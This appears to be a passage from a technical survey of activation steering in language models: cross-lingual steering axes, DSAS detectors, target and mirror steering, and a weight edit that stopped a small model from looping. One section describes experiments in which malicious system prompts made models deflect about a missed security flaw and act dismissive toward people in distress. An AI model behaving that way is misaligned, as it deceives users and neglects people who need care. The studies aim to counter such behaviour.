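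The direction of the axis also varied across languages. Its cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two extractions in Swahili had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so random variation explains little of the gap. Poor translation could explain some of it, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts and no person checked them.

The choice of axis mattered less in practice than these figures suggest. Strong steering toward the Assistant end reduced harmful answers by similar amounts with the English axis and with each language's own axis. Steering away from that end produced harmful answers only 2.1 percentage points more often with a language's own axis. A developer with limited time should probably recalibrate the threshold for each language first.

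### Adjusting the strength for each token

Capping uses the same direction to detect a problem and to correct it. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) separates the two tasks. Its method, DSAS, first released in December 2025, adds a detector to an existing steering method and uses it to set the steering strength for each token.

The detector learns from two sets of texts. One shows the unwanted behavior, such as toxic language, and the other, called the control set, is neutral material that steering should leave alone. At each layer, a simple classifier learns to tell them apart and gives each activation h a value g between 0 and 1:

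g = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·h + b))

Here θ and b are numbers that the classifier learns. If T(h) is the activation that the ordinary steering method would produce, DSAS mixes it with the original:

h′ = (1 − g)h + g·T(h)

Suppose an activation is (2, 1) and full steering would make it (2, 5). If the detector is 90% sure that the token belongs to toxic text, the result is (2, 4.6). At 5%, it is (2, 1.2), almost unchanged.

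The control set matters most when the desired behavior is narrow. If a developer wants a model to refuse more harmful requests, the examples to imitate are all refusals, which look nothing like a recipe or a poem. The detector must also be trained on such ordinary text to learn that this text needs no correction. In another version, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained the detector and the steering together. Without a penalty for changing neutral text, the detector learned values close to 1 for everything, which made the steering constant again. Supervised Transcoder Replacement uses a similar penalty to guard against damage.

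DSAS reduced toxicity with less loss of fluency and usefulness than the same steering methods at constant strength. It also beat three earlier conditional methods, including CAST, which turns steering either on or off.

Steering only when it is needed does not entirely remove the side effects. The value of g, which scales the steering, never reaches exactly zero, so neutral tokens still get a small push. The detector is also trained on the average activation of a whole text, because individual tokens are not labeled, but is then applied to one token at a time. At layers where the two sets of training texts are hard to tell apart, g stays around 0.5 and every token is steered at about half strength, unless the developer skips that layer.

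### Selective steering in long conversations

In a study that first appeared in April 2026, Herbster and colleagues tested whether selective steering keeps working over many turns. They used malicious system prompts to make models behave badly, then tried to counteract the prompts with steering. In one set of scenarios, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and was instructed to deflect when the user asked about it. In the other set, the prompt made the model dismissive toward people in distress.

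The researchers compared constant steering with two selective methods, which first measure an activation's value ρ along the honesty or compassion direction and act only if it is below a boundary m that a classifier has learned. Target steering moves every such activation to a fixed value s:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)v

Mirror steering reflects it across the boundary, with α controlling how far it goes:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)v

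With m = 2, s = 6 and α = 1, suppose one token has a value of −1 and another has 1.5, just below the boundary. Target steering moves both to 6. Mirror steering moves the first to 5 but the second only to 2.5, so the borderline token gets a much smaller correction.

The judge model's scores for Llama-3.3-70B, out of 100, and the MMLU results were:

| Method | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
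|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24 | 82.2% | 25 | 82.2% |
| Constant | 75 | about 69% | 78 | about 75% |
| Target | 77 | 65.8% | 75 | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 62 | 78.9% | 71 | 82.1% |

With a well-meaning system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion. All three methods therefore recovered most of the lost compassion and much of the lost honesty.

Mirror steering kept the most knowledge, partly because its effect was weaker. It raised honesty by 38 points, compared with 51 for constant steering. But it lost less than a tenth of a point on MMLU for each point of honesty gained, while constant steering lost about a quarter of a point, so mirror steering's advantage is probably real. On Qwen3.6-27B, the gap in honesty was wider, at 80 for constant steering and 54 for mirror. A developer who needs the strongest correction may still prefer the constant vector.

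Target steering for honesty did more damage than constant steering, even though it was meant to be selective. The damage came from its detector, a classifier trained to separate honest from dishonest answers about past mistakes, with no neutral text among the examples. In Llama, the activations for ordinary test questions lay near or below the classifier's boundary, so the method treated many harmless tokens as dishonest and moved their activations all the way to the target. Mirror steering misclassified the same tokens but barely moved those near the boundary. A control set like the one in DSAS might have prevented the error, though nobody has tested it on this task.

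Over longer conversations, all three methods kept the model honest for five turns and compassionate for ten. They differed mainly in repetition. In the compassion test with constant steering, the share of four-token sequences repeated within a single answer rose from about 4% to about 18% by the ninth turn, and the answers became less coherent. Target steering caused less repetition, and mirror steering stayed stable. A test with single questions would have missed this, because small distortions can build up as each answer becomes part of the input for the next.

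Much of the correction happened before the model wrote anything. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the tokens of the answer, not the prompt, honesty reached just 38 to 42 with any of the methods. They attribute this to steering weakening the malicious instructions while the model reads them. A developer who wants this protection therefore has to let the detector act on users' text as well, which gives it more chances to be wrong.

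The honesty vector also worked on problems that did not come from a prompt. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Llama gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Target steering cut this to 24.2% and mirror steering to 20.8%, even though the vector came from the model before fine-tuning. In the game Among Us, two impostors have to lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors toward honesty worked as intended but made them much worse at the role, raising the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and 80% with mirror steering.

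### How GPT-6 Astra stopped a small model from looping

In the experiments described so far, steering could at best preserve a model's abilities. A case from November 2026 shows that it can also make a model more useful. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, without gradient training. Qwen tended to repeat the same lines of reasoning until it ran out of space. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

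Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed Astra's edit from its logs. Astra wrote four short pieces of productive reasoning and a looping version of each, then used the difference between the two sets' means as a loop direction u. In each of the two layers it edited, 15 and 19, a matrix W turns internal values h into an output, and each column of W adds its own vector to that output when the matching value is active. Astra picked the 64 columns per layer that pushed most strongly toward looping and reversed their effect, so that a column that had added 1 unit of u now subtracted 5.

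The edit changed 0.016% of the weights, with these results:

| Measure | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The gain in following instructions was a welcome side effect, since Astra had worked only on mathematics. Looping had been spoiling those answers too.

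Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new ability to write network weights directly. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, writing with three colleagues at UC San Diego, showed that the edit is equivalent to a form of activation steering. If v lists the change to each column, the edited matrix is W + uvᵀ, and its output is

(W + uvᵀ)h = Wh + (v·h)u

The first term is the old output. The second adds the fixed direction u, with a strength that depends on the current activations h. If v = (−2, −1), the edit pushes a looping token with h = (3, 1) by −7 along u, but a productive token with h = (0.2, 0) by only −0.4. The edit therefore steers most where the columns linked to looping are most active, without a separate detector.

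Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, adds that Astra worked much as a human engineer would. It wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of text, rather than simply reading the weights.

Barry found a quicker way to choose v. He labeled tokens from the model's own answers as looping or productive, then used a standard optimization method to search for a v that pushed the looping tokens by at least a set amount and moved the productive ones as little as possible. This took minutes, while Astra had needed about eight hours. Compared with Astra's edit, the resulting edit changed an eighth as many weights and scored higher on MATH-500 in the same test (51.7% versus 50.9%), but slightly lower on IFEval.

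Adjusting the strength to the input may not have been essential, however. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) used gradients to train small edits to the same model. The edits mostly changed weights connected to values that hardly vary from token to token, so their effect was close to constant steering. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of an edit restricted to those weights. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, Syed's approach scored 39.5% on MATH-500 and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. At the full limit, Astra's edit scored 52.1% and Syed's approach about 46%, while a combination of the two reached 62.2%.

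The jump from 7.9% overstates the practical benefit. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that the original model already scores 44% to 52% on MATH-500 with its long reasoning mode turned off, which is its default setting. Someone who only wanted correct answers could have left that setting alone. Anyone who uses the edited model should test its refusals, because even a vector for JSON formatting weakened refusals in Xiong and colleagues' experiments.

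Astra tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops. Steering raised the model's mathematics score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%, because the model had no comparable fault to correct.
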